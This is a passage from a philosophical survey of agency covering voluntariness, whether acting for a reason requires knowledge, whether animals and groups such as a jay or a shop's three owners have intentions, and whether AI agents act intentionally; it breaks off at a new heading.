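Hyman also doesn't need to claim that people always use "intentionally" in a purely psychological sense. He can point out that people are less willing to say that the chairman *intended* to harm the environment than that he harmed it intentionally. People might use the verb only for what someone aims at, but the adverb partly for what they hold him responsible for. A drawback of this answer is that philosophers usually explain intention by discussing what people do intentionally, so if the adverb is partly moral, some of those discussions have been about ethics as well as psychology.

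### The captain throws his wife overboard

In *Moral Judgments and Intuitions About Freedom*, Jonathan Phillips and Knobe (2009) returned to the ship in the storm. To keep the ship from sinking, the captain throws his wife's expensive cargo overboard in one version and his wife in the other. They asked people how far they agreed that the captain was forced to do this. People tended to agree about the cargo and disagree about the wife, although the storm was the same in both versions.

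Phillips and Knobe attribute the difference to the alternatives people have in mind. Keeping the wife on board seems like something the captain should have considered, even at the risk of sinking, whereas keeping the cargo does not. Phillips, Jamie Luguri and Knobe (2015), in *Unifying Morality's Influence on Non-moral Judgments*, tested this further with stories from the earlier research. They found that people's moral judgements affected which alternatives they considered relevant. When they made alternatives seem more relevant without changing the morality of the action, people's judgements about freedom also changed.

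This moral influence supports Hyman. On his account, the captain who throws out the cargo makes a small sacrifice to escape a great danger, while the captain who throws out his wife sacrifices a life. Hyman would expect people to say that only the second captain had a choice. The researchers' idea of relevant alternatives also closely resembles his practical idea of choice. Anyone who thinks voluntariness is purely psychological has to say that the participants confused whether the captain was forced with whether he deserved forgiveness.

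There is some evidence that they were. In *The Paradox of Moral Focus*, Liane Young and Phillips (2011) asked people about stories in which one person makes another do something wrong. People tended to agree that the first person forced the second to do it, but to deny that the second was forced by the first. If either of these claims is true, so is the other, so at least some of the answers were mistaken. Perhaps people wanted to blame both characters, and adjusted their answers to suit whichever character the question was about.

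We could test these explanations with a story in which the captain does nothing wrong. Suppose the storm threatens only his sails, and he can save them by throwing out either a sack of sand or his grandfather's violin. If Hyman is right about how we judge choice, people should be more willing to say that the captain was forced to throw out the sand than that he was forced to throw out the violin, though nobody would blame him for either.

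## Whether acting for a reason requires knowledge

The captain in the storm throws out his cargo because his ship will sink unless he lightens it. He acts for this reason whether or not he acts voluntarily. On the causal theory of action, he does so if he wants to save the ship, believes that throwing out the cargo will save it, and throws out the cargo as a result. If acting for a reason is nothing more than this, the intellectual aspect of agency may reduce to the psychological one. Hyman thinks it also requires knowledge, so the captain can act for this reason only if he knows that the ship will sink unless he lightens it.

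### Reasons why and reasons for

Buckareff discusses Hyman's example of James, who goes to church because it would please his mother. That it would please her explains why he goes, and James also counts it in favour of going. Many explanations of an action cite something the agent doesn't count in its favour. For example, James may also go because his parents raised him to do as other people wish. His upbringing would then be a reason why he goes, but not a reason for which he goes, since he never considers it.

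Suppose that James's mother has lost her faith and would rather have him home for lunch. His going wouldn't please her, so that can't be why he is going. He is going because he believes that it would please her. The reason he goes is now a fact about his mind, but he still doesn't see his own belief as something in favour of going. His ground, as Hyman calls it, is what he believes, namely that going would please her.

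Occasionally a person's reason for acting is that she has a certain belief. Hornsby (2007), in *A Disjunctive Conception of Acting for Reasons*, describes a woman and a man who each act because they believe that someone is constantly following them. The woman calls the police, and her reason is that someone is following her. The man goes to the doctor because he suspects that he is paranoid, and his reason is that he has this belief.

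Davidson identified a person's reason with a belief and a desire. Michael Smith defended a similar view in "The Humean Theory of Motivation" (1987), arguing that having a motivating reason involves having a goal. We should change our beliefs when they don't match the world, but we try to change the world when it doesn't match our goals. Smith thinks that any state we try to make the world match is a desire, so a motivating reason must include a desire, along with a belief about how to satisfy it.

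This is a good argument that nobody acts for a reason without wanting something, but it does not show that the desire is part of the reason. Buckareff imagines visiting an unpleasant neighbour and moving towards the door because he wants to leave and believes that doing so will end the visit sooner. According to Hyman, Buckareff's wanting to leave and his believing this are both reasons why he moves. But his reason for moving is that it will end the visit sooner.

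So far, Smith could reply that he and Hyman merely use the word "reason" differently. But they disagree about more than a word if someone can have the right desire and a true belief, act on both, and still not act because of the fact that makes her belief true.

### The skater

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle wrote that saying a skater keeps to the edge because he knows the ice is thin gives quite a different sort of explanation from saying he does so because he believes it is thin. Hornsby develops this remark into an argument.

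Edna keeps to the edge of a pond because the ice in the middle is thin. We might try to explain this "because" with two conditions. The first is that Edna keeps to the edge because she believes that the ice is thin. The second is that the thinness of the ice is in fact a reason for her to do so.

Another skater, Edmund, meets both conditions. A normally reliable friend has told him that the ice in the middle is thin. The friend has no idea whether it is, but wants to keep Edmund away from there. By chance the ice is thin, so Edmund has a true belief, has good grounds for it, and keeps to the edge as a result. Yet Hornsby denies that he keeps to the edge because the ice is thin, since he would have been told the same thing and done the same if it had been thick.

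Edna and Edmund both have a justified true belief that the ice is thin, but only Edna knows it. Since Gettier's 1963 paper, most philosophers have accepted that someone can have a justified true belief without knowing. Hornsby concludes that the thinness of the ice is not Edmund's reason for acting, because he does not know that the ice is thin. More generally, she holds that someone who acts because something is the case must know that it is the case. Hyman and Peter Unger also argue for this requirement from cases of lucky true belief.

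This is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how weak the rival explanations are. But even before we consider those rivals, the example is a problem for a simple belief-desire theory, because Edna and Edmund can have the same desires and the same beliefs, all of them true, while only Edna responds to the state of the ice.

Hornsby accepts that both skaters keep to the edge because they believe that the ice is thin, but this leaves open whether they know it. If a skater knows that the ice is thin, that fact is her reason, and if she doesn't, she acts on a mere belief. So Hornsby does not think that Edna has two reasons, the thin ice and her belief in it.

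The requirement differs from Anscombe's claim about practical knowledge, which concerns what a person knows about her own action rather than about her reasons. Davidson's writer does not know whether he is making ten legible copies, but he may know that there are ten people on the committee.

### Acting on a false belief

A cashier threatened with a toy gun does not know that the robber will shoot her, because he can't. If acting for a reason always requires knowledge, she opens the till for no reason, which is hard to accept. Jonathan Dancy, in *Practical Reality* (2000), held that a person's reason can be something false. Drake observes in *Motivating Reason to Slow the Factive Turn in Epistemology* that philosophers of action have been taking such views more seriously, while epistemologists have been moving towards holding that reasons must be facts.

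Hornsby agrees that people with false beliefs can have reasons. Ann tells Sam to meet her at a café on Beech Street, then realises that the café is somewhere else. Sam still believes it is on Beech Street, so he has a reason to go there, even though there is no reason for him to go there. Someone might say that his belief merely explains his walk, as a structural flaw explains why a bridge collapsed. Hornsby replies that a bridge never has a reason to collapse, whereas we can ask whether Sam is being sensible, and in this case he is.

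She adds that we understand Sam only because we understand people who act on facts. If Ann had been on Beech Street, that would have been a reason to go there, so we can see why Sam, who thinks she is there, sets off. On this view, the belief-desire theorist is wrong to start from belief. He could answer that acting on a belief is the more basic notion, and that acting on a fact is just acting on a belief that is true and has the right sort of origin, but he then has to say what sort of origin is right.

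*Acting for Reasons* (Hyman 2011), a reply to Dancy, distinguishes two ideas of a reason, as a premise from which someone's action or deliberation can proceed and as a fact that can guide her. Hyman thinks that only the second requires knowledge. A person can act for a reason in the first sense even if the premise is false or she does not believe it. For example, an engineer may design a footbridge on the assumption that an elephant will cross it, while being quite sure that none ever will.

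This seems to settle the disputed entry in the table of robberies. The cashier facing the toy gun and the cashier facing the real one each act on the premise that the robber will shoot unless she complies. If the cashier facing the real gun knows that he will, that fact guides her too, whereas no such fact guides the cashier facing the toy gun.

The distinction is a problem for Hyman because, if "acting for a reason" has a sense that does not require knowledge, his knowledge requirement applies only to the other sense. His opponents could say that theirs is the sense that matters for understanding people. But the engineer is a problem for them too, since she doesn't believe her premise.

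Decision theory suggests a different objection. In *Knowledge and Action* (2008), John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley describe a standard picture on which knowledge has nothing to do with rational action. On this picture, a rational person weighs each possible outcome by how good or bad it would be and how confident she is that it will happen. She may take an umbrella when she is only 40% confident of rain, and so does not know that it will rain.

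A defender of the requirement can say that a person who takes an umbrella does so because it may well rain, which she knows. This reply works when the person knows something about the chances, but it works badly for a gambler who backs a horse on a hunch. Hyman would probably have to say that the gambler acts on a premise and that no fact about the horse guides him, which seems a reasonable description of gambling.

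### The invaders and the gin

The most direct challenge comes from an old example about barns. A driver passes through a district full of painted barn fronts, happens to look at the one real barn, and correctly believes that it is a barn. Many philosophers deny that he knows this, because any of the fakes would have fooled him. Unlike Edmund, however, the driver holds his belief because of the fact itself.

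Nick Hughes, in *Is Knowledge the Ability to ϕ for the Reason That P?* (2014), and Dustin Locke, in a 2015 paper, separately used examples of this kind to argue against the knowledge requirement. Cunningham (2018), in *Knowledgeably Responding to Reasons*, sets out Locke's version. Aliens who look exactly like Edmund's mother have invaded his home. Any of them would have told him the ice was safe. By luck he asks his real mother, who inspected the ice that morning and tells him it is too thin, so he stays off it. Locke thinks Edmund stays off the ice because it is too thin, but does not know that it is too thin, since he could so easily have asked an alien.

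If this is right, a person can act because of a fact without knowing it. Locke proposes that the fact need only help to explain the person's belief. This rule also gives the right answer in the case where Edmund's friend misled him, because the state of the ice had nothing to do with what the friend said. Locke's rule therefore seems to explain everything that Hornsby's requirement explains, as well as the alien case.

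Cunningham has three replies, each of which concedes more to Locke than the one before.

His first reply is that Locke's verdict is less obvious than it looks. As with Davidson's climber, a cause that would make sense of someone's action need not be his reason for acting. In Cunningham's example, a poor climber's nerves cause him to refuse to go up a cliff. He also thinks that being nervous is an excellent reason to refuse, but he does not refuse for that reason. Perhaps we notice that the thin ice is among the causes of Edmund's staying off, and mistake this for his acting in light of it. That is possible, but Edmund has no attack of nerves. He asks about the ice, believes the answer and acts accordingly, so the comparison does little to weaken Locke's verdict.

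The second reply is better. At a party, Gordon sees a dozen or so glasses that all seem to contain gin and tonic. Only one does, and he happens to pick it up and take a sip. Does he drink because the glass contains gin and tonic? He could easily have reasoned in the same way and drunk from a glass that contained something else, so it looks like an accident that his action fits the fact. If Gordon's action fits the fact only by accident, so does Edmund's.

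Locke could answer that this sort of luck does not stop people from acting in the light of a fact. But philosophers point to the same luck when they deny that Gordon and Edmund have knowledge. Luck could prevent Gordon's belief from being properly connected with the fact without preventing his action from being so connected, but Locke needs to explain why it would.

In his third reply, Cunningham attacks Locke's rule with three examples. Billy catches a bus to Main Street because all the coffee houses are there. He packs his case because he has a flight tomorrow. On the way to the airport he wonders about delays because there will probably be a storm. He knows all three facts, but none of them explains why he believes it. For instance, he believes he has a flight because he remembers booking it, and tomorrow's flight can't have caused today's belief.

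A looser rule might require only that the belief result from facts that make it probable. That handles Billy's case, but it again counts the misled Edmund as acting on the fact that the ice is thin, because a reliable friend's word makes that probable. Cunningham considers other repairs and finds that each counts either Edmund or Gordon as acting on the fact.

Locke has since acknowledged a similar problem in the related debate about when learning the origin of a belief should make us give it up. In *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, Korman and Locke accept that simple theories requiring an explanatory connection between beliefs and facts fail for beliefs about the future, and they look for a more careful theory. A more careful rule for action may also be possible. Cunningham shows that the knowledge requirement does better than existing rivals, but this doesn't show that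 it is true.

A quicker reply is that the second Edmund may know that the ice is too thin, since his mother inspected it and told him. Cunningham has some sympathy with this reply but does not rely on it. García Rodríguez (2018), in *Fake Barns and Our Epistemological Theorizing*, argues that people in fake-barn cases have limited knowledge, and that our intuitions conflict because it is unclear which visual ability we have in mind. If he is right, the examples don't show that someone can act on a fact without knowing it.

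### Knowledge as an ability

Hyman holds that acting for a reason requires knowledge, and he makes the stronger claim that knowing a fact is the ability to be guided by it. On his view, someone knows that the ice is thin if and only if she can do things for the reason that it is thin.

The things people do for reasons include thinking and feeling. Edna can keep to the edge, warn her brother, doubt the weather forecast or feel afraid, all because the ice is thin. Knowledge is therefore unlike the ability to swim, which people exercise in one kind of activity. In *Knowledge as a Capacity*, Longworth (2025) calls it an "adverbial" capacity because it appears in *how* someone does what she does. He credits Hyman and Michael Kremer with finding this idea in Ryle.

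Longworth reports a counterexample from Timothy Williamson. A woman whose eyes are open can close them and then do something because they are closed. So she seems to have the ability to act for that reason already, although she doesn't know that her eyes are closed, because they aren't. Hyman replies that nobody can act because her eyes are closed while they are open. Longworth points out that this reply doesn't help when the fact already holds. Suppose it is raining and someone indoors hasn't noticed. She could glance out of the window and then take her coat because it is raining. The best answer is that she can acquire the ability but doesn't have it yet, just as a person who could learn Greek can't yet speak it.

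Forgetfulness raises a different problem. A man may know the date of his wedding anniversary but be unable to bring it to mind all day, so it can't guide him. Hyman might compare him to a swimmer with cramp, who still has the ability to swim. But Longworth suggests that the man lacks something more specific, namely conscious awareness of the fact. The Oxford philosopher John Cook Wilson thought that knowledge was fundamentally a capacity for this awareness. Aristotle compared knowledge with sight, which does not make or shape anything, though we could hardly move about without it.

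On this rival view, knowledge makes facts available and other capacities enable us to act on them. Longworth argues that the knowledge requirement cannot decide between the two views, since it implies only that knowledge is necessary for acting on a fact, not that it is sufficient. The rival view also fits some ordinary explanations. It is natural to say that Edmund can't be guided by the state of the ice because he doesn't know about it, but odd to say that he doesn't know about it because it can't guide him. If knowing and being able to be guided were the same thing, neither should explain the other.

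Hyman's step from the requirement to a definition of knowledge is therefore the weaker part of his case. The definition is attractive mainly because it might explain why knowledge is worth having.

### The road to Larissa

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates imagines a man who knows the road to Larissa, and another who has never travelled it but has a true opinion about which road it is. Both will get there, which raises the question of why we prize knowledge more than true opinion.

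Socrates answers that true opinions are like the statues of Daedalus, which run away unless somebody ties them down. Working out why an opinion is true ties it down and turns it into knowledge. Many philosophers have read this as a definition of knowledge. According to Wolfsdorf (2020), in *Plato on Knowledge*, the *Meno* treats knowledge as true belief with an additional component. But *The Distinction in Kind between Knowledge and Belief* (Antognazza, 2020) notes that Socrates immediately calls his account guesswork, and claims to know only that knowledge and true opinion differ.

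Hyman (2010), in *The Road to Larissa*, calls the answer ingenious but denies that it solves the puzzle. One difficulty is that a stubborn man may keep a true opinion for life, while people lose knowledge as they get older. Hyman argues that nobody can solve the puzzle while thinking of knowledge as a kind of belief. A possible reason is that if knowledge is true belief plus something else, the true belief is already enough to get the traveller to Larissa, so the extra ingredient contributes nothing.

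If knowledge is the ability to be guided by facts, the two travellers differ from the start. Both take the left-hand road, but only the one who knows the way takes it because it leads to Larissa. The other takes it because he believes that it does, and the fact plays no part in guiding him. Similarly, a working weathervane and one that has rusted pointing west both point the right way when the wind blows from the west, but only the working one is a guide to the wind.

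Hyman's answer explains well why knowledge is a better guide than true opinion, but it does less to explain why the traveller should care. When the wind is from the west, a sailor loses nothing by trusting the rusted vane, and a man who wants only to reach Larissa loses nothing by having a lucky true opinion. Hyman can say that we value the ability because we have many journeys to make and can't count on luck for all of them. That explains why it is good to be someone who knows things, but not how knowing the way would make this particular trip better.

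### Reasons without the requirement

If the knowledge requirement holds, acting because of a fact is not the same as being moved by a belief and a desire, even if the belief is true and well grounded. The two cashiers in the real and toy gun cases differed in this way, but one of them had a false belief. Edna and Edmund are a stronger pair because both are right about the ice. On this view, explaining how they differ requires the concept of knowledge, which belongs to the intellectual family.

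A philosopher might still call knowledge psychological. Antognazza explains that Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), takes knowing to be a state of mind, and believing something to be, roughly, treating it as if one knew it. Williamson's view would again make acting for a reason depend on states of mind, but it would not help Smith or Davidson, who hoped that belief would be enough.

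If acting for a reason does not require knowledge, Hyman loses one argument that the aspects of agency are distinct, but his opponents do not yet have a reduction. They might adopt a successful version of Locke's rule, and say that someone acts because of a fact when the fact explains her belief and the belief moves her. This rule would still distinguish Edna from the Edmund whose friend misled him. But the difference would lie in how the fact gives rise to the belief, so the rule would do more to reduce the intellectual aspect to the physical one than to the psychological one.

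A complete reduction to the psychological aspect would also have to explain belief, which is an intellectual concept, in terms of desires and aims. Robert Stalnaker proposed in *Inquiry* (1984) that to believe that P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. This definition still refers to "one's other beliefs", which shows how hard it is to eliminate the concept of belief.

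Antognazza reports that Hyman defines belief in terms of knowledge, rather than the reverse. On his view, to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel as one normally would if one knew it. If he is right, explaining James's churchgoing by a belief and a desire already uses the concept of knowledge. This would be so even if Locke's Edmund stays off the ice because it is thin without knowing that it is thin.

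## Whether animals and groups can have intentions

A dog barking up an empty tree may well believe that a cat is there, by Hyman's definition of belief. Davidson thinks that dogs have no beliefs, and therefore no intentions. Since he also thinks that acting requires doing something intentionally, he seems committed to saying that dogs do not act.

On the will-based view, only a creature with a will can act, and any creature with a will also acts intentionally. So if a dog has no intentions, it never chases anything, which is harder to accept than that it has no intentions. If we separate the question of whether a creature acts from the question of whether it has intentions, we can say that a dog acts and leave open whether it intends anything. Hyman says the same about spiders, swarms and universities.

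### The dog and the oak

Davidson's *Rational Animals* (1982) discusses an example from Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this, puts its paws on the oak and barks up at the branches. Malcolm says that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

The oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, or the reverse, but it is hard to see what the difference would be for a dog. Davidson also doubts that the dog can think of anything as a tree. Someone who has the concept of a tree believes many general things about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn. There is no fixed list of these beliefs, but we would not say that someone who held none of them was thinking about trees.

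Roskies replies in *Davidson on Believers* that even if beliefs and sentences both have precise content, it does not follow that beliefs need language. That would follow only if nothing but language could have precise content. Davidson says only that these considerations make thought without language unlikely. His main argument is that nobody can have beliefs without the concept of belief, or have that concept without language.

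To support the claim that believers need the concept of belief, Davidson describes a man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and is surprised to find no coin. The man is surprised because he notices that his earlier belief was false, so he has a belief about a belief. Davidson thinks that having any belief requires having many, and that anyone with that many must be open to surprises of this kind. But the example only makes it plausible that surprise requires the concept of belief. It doesn't show that every believer can be surprised, since a dog might replace one belief with another without noticing that it had been wrong.

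Davidson thinks that the concept of belief requires language because the concept involves the idea of a world that is a certain way whatever anyone thinks. People who talk to one another have this idea, since they can disagree about the same thing. He admits that he cannot prove there is no other way to get it, and offers a comparison instead. Someone who cannot move can tell which direction an object is in but not how far away it is, because working out the distance takes a second bearing from another place. Davidson thinks that, similarly, two creatures who respond to the same object and talk to each other can each come to think of it as part of a world they share.

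Roskies objects that two creatures could do this by acting together without speaking. She also argues that a creature must already regard the other as part of the outside world before the other can help it form the idea of an outside world.

Her main objection is that at least one of Davidson's claims is false however we understand "the concept of belief". Suppose that having the concept means understanding that other people can have false beliefs. Most psychologists think children come to understand this at about four, but two-year-olds already tell us where they think a ball is, so they have beliefs before they have the concept. Some psychologists think that infants understand false beliefs much earlier, before they can talk. If so, the concept does not require language.

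Having the concept may instead mean only grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies thinks babies show this grasp when events surprise them. In an experiment by Karen Wynn (1992), five-month-olds watched her put one toy behind a screen and then another. When she lowered the screen, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Davidson could reply that the babies expected two toys but did not notice that they had been wrong. This reply is fair, since looking longer need not involve a belief about a belief. But it also means a baby can have an expectation, and see it fail, without the kind of surprise he describes. He therefore needs another reason to deny that the expectation was a belief.

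*Animals, thoughts and concepts* defends the more moderate view that animals can have simple thoughts. On this view, the dog may think that the cat is up there without thinking anything about oaks. The paper rejects Davidson's claim that belief requires the concept of belief, but draws on his other arguments. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, regards the question as moot because the dispute is about whether our concept of belief properly applies to animals, not about what animals are like.

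### Agents without beliefs

In *Animal Agency*, Steward (2009) argues that animals can be agents even if they have no beliefs. She borrows Wittgenstein's example of a cock that calls the hens by crowing. Wittgenstein remarks that the scene looks quite different if we imagine the crowing setting the hens in motion by physical causation alone. We need not suppose the cock believes that crowing will bring the hens. If he runs across the yard, we may say that he saw a dog, wanted shade or was trying to reach the hens. Steward points out that "see", "want" and "try" do not need a clause beginning with "that", as "believe" usually does.

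She also draws on research with infants. György Gergely and colleagues (1995) showed twelve-month-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over an obstacle to reach a large circle. They then removed the obstacle. The babies looked longer when the small circle jumped as before than when it went straight to the large one, apparently because they expected it to take the most efficient route. They could expect this without attributing any beliefs to the circle. This suggests that the concept of an agent with a goal is simpler than that of a believer. It does not show that any particular animal has goals, since the infants seemed to apply the concept to a circle, which had none.

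Steward agrees that first impressions can mislead. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, seems to swim with a purpose, but a few simple equations describe its movements, and chemical processes explain them. She concludes that it is not an agent, because there is nothing left for it to control.

Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, draws the line much lower. He counts the swimming of a paramecium as primitive agency because the whole organism swims by coordinating its parts, even though it has no mind. He and Steward agree that a creature can act without beliefs, but she thinks that an agent must have some form of subjectivity. On this point Burge is closer to Hyman, who says that an acid acts even though we can describe its effects with equations too. If Steward is right, agency in her sense depends partly on psychological concepts, though not on intention in any demanding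 sense.

Anscombe also attributes intentions to animals. In *Intention*, she says that a cat crouching and slinking along with its eyes on a bird is stalking the bird. The cat's movements have the same order as those of the man at the pump, although the cat cannot tell us why it is crouching. *An Anscombean Approach to Animal Agency* develops her theory to distinguish what animals do from both the growth of plants and self-conscious human action.

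Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, thinks that animals can act for reasons they have not put into concepts. They need to be able to pursue the same end by different means, so that when one way of getting something fails, they can try another. By this standard, a moth that keeps flying into a light shows little sign of having an intention, while a squirrel that tries several routes to a bird feeder shows more.

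### Planning breakfast

Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007) tested whether birds can provide for a future need in *Planning for the Future by Western Scrub-jays*. Scrub-jays hide food and come back for it later. Every morning for six days, the researchers confined each of eight jays to one of two compartments at opposite ends of its cage. They always gave the bird a breakfast of powdered nuts, which it could not hide, in one compartment and nothing in the other. Then one evening they unexpectedly provided whole pine nuts and let the jays hide them in either compartment. The birds hid about three times as many in the compartment where they had gone without breakfast.

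Because the researchers had not let the jays hide food there before, the birds could not have learned that doing so would help them. But they may simply have tended to hide food where they had been hungry. In a second experiment, the researchers provided breakfast in both compartments, always peanuts in one and dog food in the other. The jays then tended to hide each food in the compartment that did not usually have it, which hunger alone cannot explain.

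The jays might still have followed a rule of thumb, such as hiding each food where it had been missing. The experiments are good evidence that what a jay has learned about a place guides where it hides food, and that it does not act only on its present needs, but they are weaker evidence that it thinks about tomorrow morning. A causal theorist could reasonably say that the jay's memories and desires led it to hide the nuts there, and that it did so intentionally. Davidson would reply that the jay has no beliefs or desires, though it is useful to describe it as if it did.

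### Three owners and a security screen

Groups of people can use language, so Davidson's argument is a weaker objection to the idea that they have intentions. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups have beliefs and intentions of their own. They define an agent as a system that represents how things are, has goals, and can act on its representations to achieve those goals.

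Suppose Joan, Peter and Ruth own the shop where the robbery took place. They agree that they should install a security screen if and only if another robbery is likely and a screen would prevent it. They vote as follows.

| | Is another robbery likely? | Would a screen prevent it? | Should the shop install one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Peter | Yes | No | No |
| Ruth | No | Yes | No |
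| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each owner's answers are consistent, but if the group adopts the majority view on every question, it accepts both conditions for installing a screen and still refuses to install one.

In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a procedure accepts any consistent views the members may hold, treats the members equally, and decides every question in the same way, based only on their answers to that question. For some combinations of views, it will leave a question unanswered or give inconsistent answers.

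The owners can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the two conditions and accepting whatever follows. The group then decides to install a screen, although two of the three owners think it should not. If they add a third condition, that the shop can afford the screen, the group can even decide to install a screen that all three owners oppose. This happens when each owner rejects a different condition, because each condition still passes by two votes to one.

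A group therefore cannot always adopt the majority view on each question and keep its attitudes consistent. List and Pettit infer that the group's attitude to the screen is its own, although it depends on the members' attitudes taken together.

### Do the people do all the intending?

An opponent can accept the whole example and still deny that the group intends anything. The owners vote, Joan signs the order and a fitter drills the holes. Each intends to do their own part, and the owners also intend to abide by the vote.

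The mismatch between the owners' opinions and the group's decision does not refute this. Three people may have an average height that none of them has, but this does not mean there is a fourth person of that height. Similarly, the decision about the screen may be only the result of applying a rule to the owners' votes.

People can also intend to do something together without forming a further agent that has the intention. On Bratman's account, two people share an intention to paint a house if, roughly, each intends that they paint it together, their plans are compatible, and all this is common knowledge between them.

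The best reply on behalf of List and Pettit is that a group's decisions, unlike an average height, guide what the group does later. Once the owners have recorded their decision, they order the screen, set aside the money and turn down other uses for the money. If they later decide that another robbery is unlikely, they have to cancel the order or change their policy. Anyone trying to predict what the shop will do would learn more from the minutes of the meeting than from asking each owner whether the screen is a good idea.

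Opponents can still explain this by each owner's intention to stick to the decision the rule produced. Both sides then agree about what everybody does, but disagree about whether a decision that plays the role of an intention in a group's conduct *is* an intention, or whether only the owners have intentions.

### Dennett's intentional stance

In "True Believers" (1981), Daniel Dennett argues that something really has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in enough detail by taking what he calls the intentional stance. To take this stance, we treat the thing as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires. Jays and well-organised groups probably meet this standard.

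According to Roskies, Davidson also thinks that a creature has beliefs and desires because it is possible to interpret it as having them. But he does not think that successful prediction is enough. In Davidson's example, a person who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles sees one following a plane. He may have no better explanation than that the missile wants to destroy the plane, and he may even be justified in giving it, but he is wrong. It was the designers who wanted to destroy planes, and they built the missile to do so. Davidson adds that a missile's behavior is not nearly varied enough for it to count as a thinking thing.

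Dennett has a partial answer to the charge that his view implies that everything has beliefs. Supposing that a lectern wants to stay where it is would let us predict that it will not move, but we already knew that, so the supposition gains us nothing. This answer rules out beliefs in lecterns but not in missiles or thermostats. Dennett accepts that even a thermostat has something like beliefs, and thinks it differs from a person only in degree. Critics who find this absurd think he has described when it is useful to talk of beliefs rather than when something has them.

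Davidson's climber is another difficulty for Dennett. Someone who knew what the climber wanted and believed might correctly predict that he would let go, although he does not let go intentionally. Dennett can reply that one prediction is not enough, and that we should ask what the climber would have done if, for example, opening his hand had not released the rope. This is a good answer, but like Bishop's and Peacocke's versions of the causal theory, it relies on how the climber's movements would have varied with his aims.

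### What an intention might require

Those who think Dennett's standard is too low add different conditions. Davidson requires language. He and other causal theorists also require that the agent's own mental states cause what it does. John Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), argues that a state can be a genuine mental state, such as an intention, only if it could in principle become conscious. Hurley requires that an animal respond to reasons, as shown by how it adjusts its means to its ends.

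| Condition | Does a jay meet it? | Do the shop's owners meet it as a group? |
|---|---|---|
| Language | No | Yes, through their members' speech |
| A causal role for the agent's own states | Probably | Disputed, since the members' states may do all the work |
| Consciousness | Probably | Apparently not, though each member is conscious |
| Responsiveness to reasons | To some extent | Yes, if they revise their decisions when the facts change |
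| Success of the intentional stance | Yes, within limits | Yes, if they follow their own decisions |

Responsiveness to reasons can also mean the ability to ask whether a reason is a good one, which is more demanding than what Hurley means. Korsgaard holds that a person can ask whether her fear is a good reason to run, while a deer cannot. If intention required this ability, a jay would have no intentions. But the owners can ask whether the risk of a robbery is a good reason to buy a screen, and their group can act on the answer.

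The jay and the group therefore tend to fail different conditions for having intentions. A philosopher who requires language but not consciousness can attribute intentions to the shop's owners as a group but not to the jay, while one who requires consciousness but not language can do the reverse. Hyman can say that the jay hid the nuts and the group bought the screen without choosing between these views, since both brought about a change, as his definition requires.

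## Whether AI systems can act intentionally

Engineers call a computer program an "agent" when it can work towards a goal over many steps, for example by searching the web, running code and sending messages, without a person approving each step. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text. Facal (2026) points out in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that AI researchers often use the word "agent" without supposing that the system has subjectivity or moral responsibility, so their usage does not fit well with that of philosophers.

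Unlike the jay, an AI agent uses language, and unlike the shop's owners, it has no members whose intentions could stand in for its own. The main positions differ on what it would need to act intentionally.

| Position | Does it act? | Does it intend anything? | Does it act for reasons? | Does it act voluntarily? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will-based view | Only if it has volitions | Only if it has volitions | Only if a motive moves its will | Only if it has volitions |
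| Causal theory | Only if it does something intentionally | Yes, if its own beliefs and desires cause its outputs in the right way | Yes, on the same condition | Left open |
| Reason-based view | Perhaps, as animals do | Only if it can answer for what it does | Only if it can treat something as a reason | Depends largely on its reasons |
| Distinctness view | Yes | Depends on whether it has aims | Depends on whether facts can guide it | Depends on whether it can have a choice |

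### What an AI agent causes

Hyman counts machines among complex agents. A program that deletes a file brings about a change, so on his definition it acts. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, also requires that an agent be able to learn to improve its effects, which an AI system can do but a sea wave changing the shore cannot. He denies that language models think, reason or understand anything, and concludes that we have "liberated agency from intelligence". The distinctness view is compatible with this claim because it allows something to have the physical aspect of agency without the intellectual one.

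Wong (2025) objects that Floridi and many others assume that artificial systems can act. The objection is fair if acting takes more than causing changes and learning from them. Floridi's evidence that the models lack intelligence is also out of date. In January 2023 ChatGPT could not name the only daughter of Laura's mother, but current models solve far harder problems. Floridi still holds the view, however. The announcement of a later talk, Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, repeats that successful agency no longer requires intelligence, and suggests asking what kind of agents these systems are instead of whether they "really" think.

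It is harder to say what acts when an AI system deletes a file. A language model only produces text, and other software turns some of that text into commands and carries them out. Hyman's idea of functional integration suggests an answer. We say that a spider spins its web, though only its glands make silk. Similarly, we can say that the whole system deletes the file when its model, memory and tools work together.

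In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) measures artificial agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning, and acting for reasons. One system can score higher than another on planning but lower on efficacy, so it may be impossible to say which is more of an agent. On Dung's account, a plain language model has no efficacy, since it only gives people text to act on. It also lacks even minimal autonomy, because it does nothing until somebody prompts it. An agent that runs its own code for hours does much better on efficacy, though somebody still has to start it. Dung also thinks an agent must have goals, so he would deny that an acid acts.

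Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, think that agency emerges from social interactions and can vary with the observer, and they reject the search for it inside the system. They also suggest that companies may gain from persuading the public that models are agents, since blame then shifts from the company to the model. That is a good reason to be careful about assigning blame. But what a program causes does not vary with the observer, since a file it deletes is gone whoever is watching.

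### A test for intention

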